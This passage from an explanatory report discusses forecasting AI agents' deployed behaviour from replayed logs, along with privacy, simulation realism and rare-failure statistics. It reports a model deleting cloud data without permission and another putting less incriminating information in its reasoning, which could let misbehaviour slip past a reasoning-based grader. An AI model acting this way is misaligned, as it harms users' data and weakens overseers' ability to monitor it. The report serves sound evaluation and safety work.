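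WildChat's users gave more specific consent. In return for free access to a chatbot, they agreed to let researchers collect and publish their anonymized conversations. But people who expect publication may avoid sensitive subjects such as mental health, so the log could underrepresent those subjects.

Logs of negotiations and work raise further problems because they involve more than one person. A buyer who agrees to share a negotiation can't consent for the seller. An employee's coding session may contain passwords or customers' data, and a tool simulator with access to company services could expose more. An evaluator who tests another company's hosted model also sends that company the prefix.

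Removing names may not be enough to prevent identification, since GPT-4o identified a company from a masked earnings call. Removing more detail can change the decision. Without the photo of a scratched camera, for instance, the agent lacks the reason for the buyer's low offer. Evaluators can limit the risk of identification by running branches inside the organization that already holds the log and publishing only totals, as OpenAI did.

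### Follow-up studies

OpenAI has continued to use the method, but it has published few new checks of its forecasts. It acknowledges in the GPT-5.6 report that it couldn't fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had since changed the simulation. An evaluator can avoid this problem by keeping the original software and rerunning it after the model's release.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the company compared r(5.6 → 5.5) with r(5.5 → 5.5) instead of with GPT-5.5's real rate. The two simulated rates come from the same environment, so some of the errors caused by the simulation cancel.

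The simulation of employees' coding sessions predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often do things that users would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. When OpenAI monitored real use inside the company, it found increases of similar size. This is good evidence for the method, but the prediction didn't rely only on an older model's logs, because some of the prefixes came from sessions with a nearly final version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

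OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra was also less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The grader may have missed some misbehavior if it still relied on the model's reasoning, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

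As of early December 2026, no outside group appears to have replicated the forecasts, and a full replication would need private data. Other companies use related methods. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests customer-service agents with simulated conversations and invented tool responses. Nubank uses these tests to find faults and choose which versions to try, but bases its final decisions on results with real customers.

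### Games, negotiations and long tasks

The same kind of forecast could work for a bargaining agent. An evaluator might show the agent 10,000 old listings, predict that it will open below 75% of the asking price in 30% of negotiations, and check that prediction after release. The prediction should be fairly accurate if the new listings resemble the old ones, because the agent makes its opening offer before the seller responds.

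Predicting how often the agent will get the camera is harder, because that depends on the sellers' replies. OpenAI's preliminary experiments showed no meaningful benefit from simulating more than one turn, but the study dealt with predicting misbehavior that a grader could see in a single reply. For mental health and self-harm, the company also tests models in long conversations with simulated users, because some problems appear only over many messages.

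Longer simulations also depend on how realistic the simulated person is. In *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), customer-service agents succeeded 61% of the time with people, 40% with a basic simulated customer built on Llama 3.1 8B, and 70% with one built on GPT-5.4 Mini.

Coding sessions are more promising because one turn can include many actions before the user speaks again. If the agent has the right files and tools, the evaluator can let it finish a substantial piece of work without simulating anyone. However, the study didn't test projects in which people repeatedly change their requests.

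Prefix error is a form of distribution shift, so it will probably be larger when an agent replaces a person than when GPT-5.4 replaces GPT-5.2. Once evaluators have some live runs, they can measure it without rerunning the human. Suppose an agent walks away in 6% of branches from human negotiations, in 12% of simulated branches from its own negotiations, and in 10% of live runs. The human prefixes halve the rate and the simulated environment raises it by a fifth, so the 6% forecast is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 of the live rate.

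Even very large logs can miss rare failures. OpenAI estimates that its experiments couldn't measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Most logs of human decisions are far smaller. If an agent never makes a disastrous offer in 1,000 independent branches, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such offers is about 0.3%.

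In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) give an upper limit on the chance that the next test session reveals a new type of failure. They build on the Good–Turing estimate of this chance, which divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If five types have each appeared once in 1,000 sessions, the estimate is about 0.5%. The upper limit remains valid however often the developer checks it, so testing can stop once the limit is low enough. It covers all new types of failure together and doesn't account for how much harm each would do.

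These estimates also assume that future use will resemble the test sessions, or differ from them in known ways. OpenAI's researchers warn that their results don't show that the forecasts would stay accurate if a model's abilities changed suddenly. If a new bargaining agent can inspect photos or pay instantly, people may use it for kinds of sales that aren't in any earlier log. The evaluator would need to write new tests for those sales and try the agent on a few real ones.
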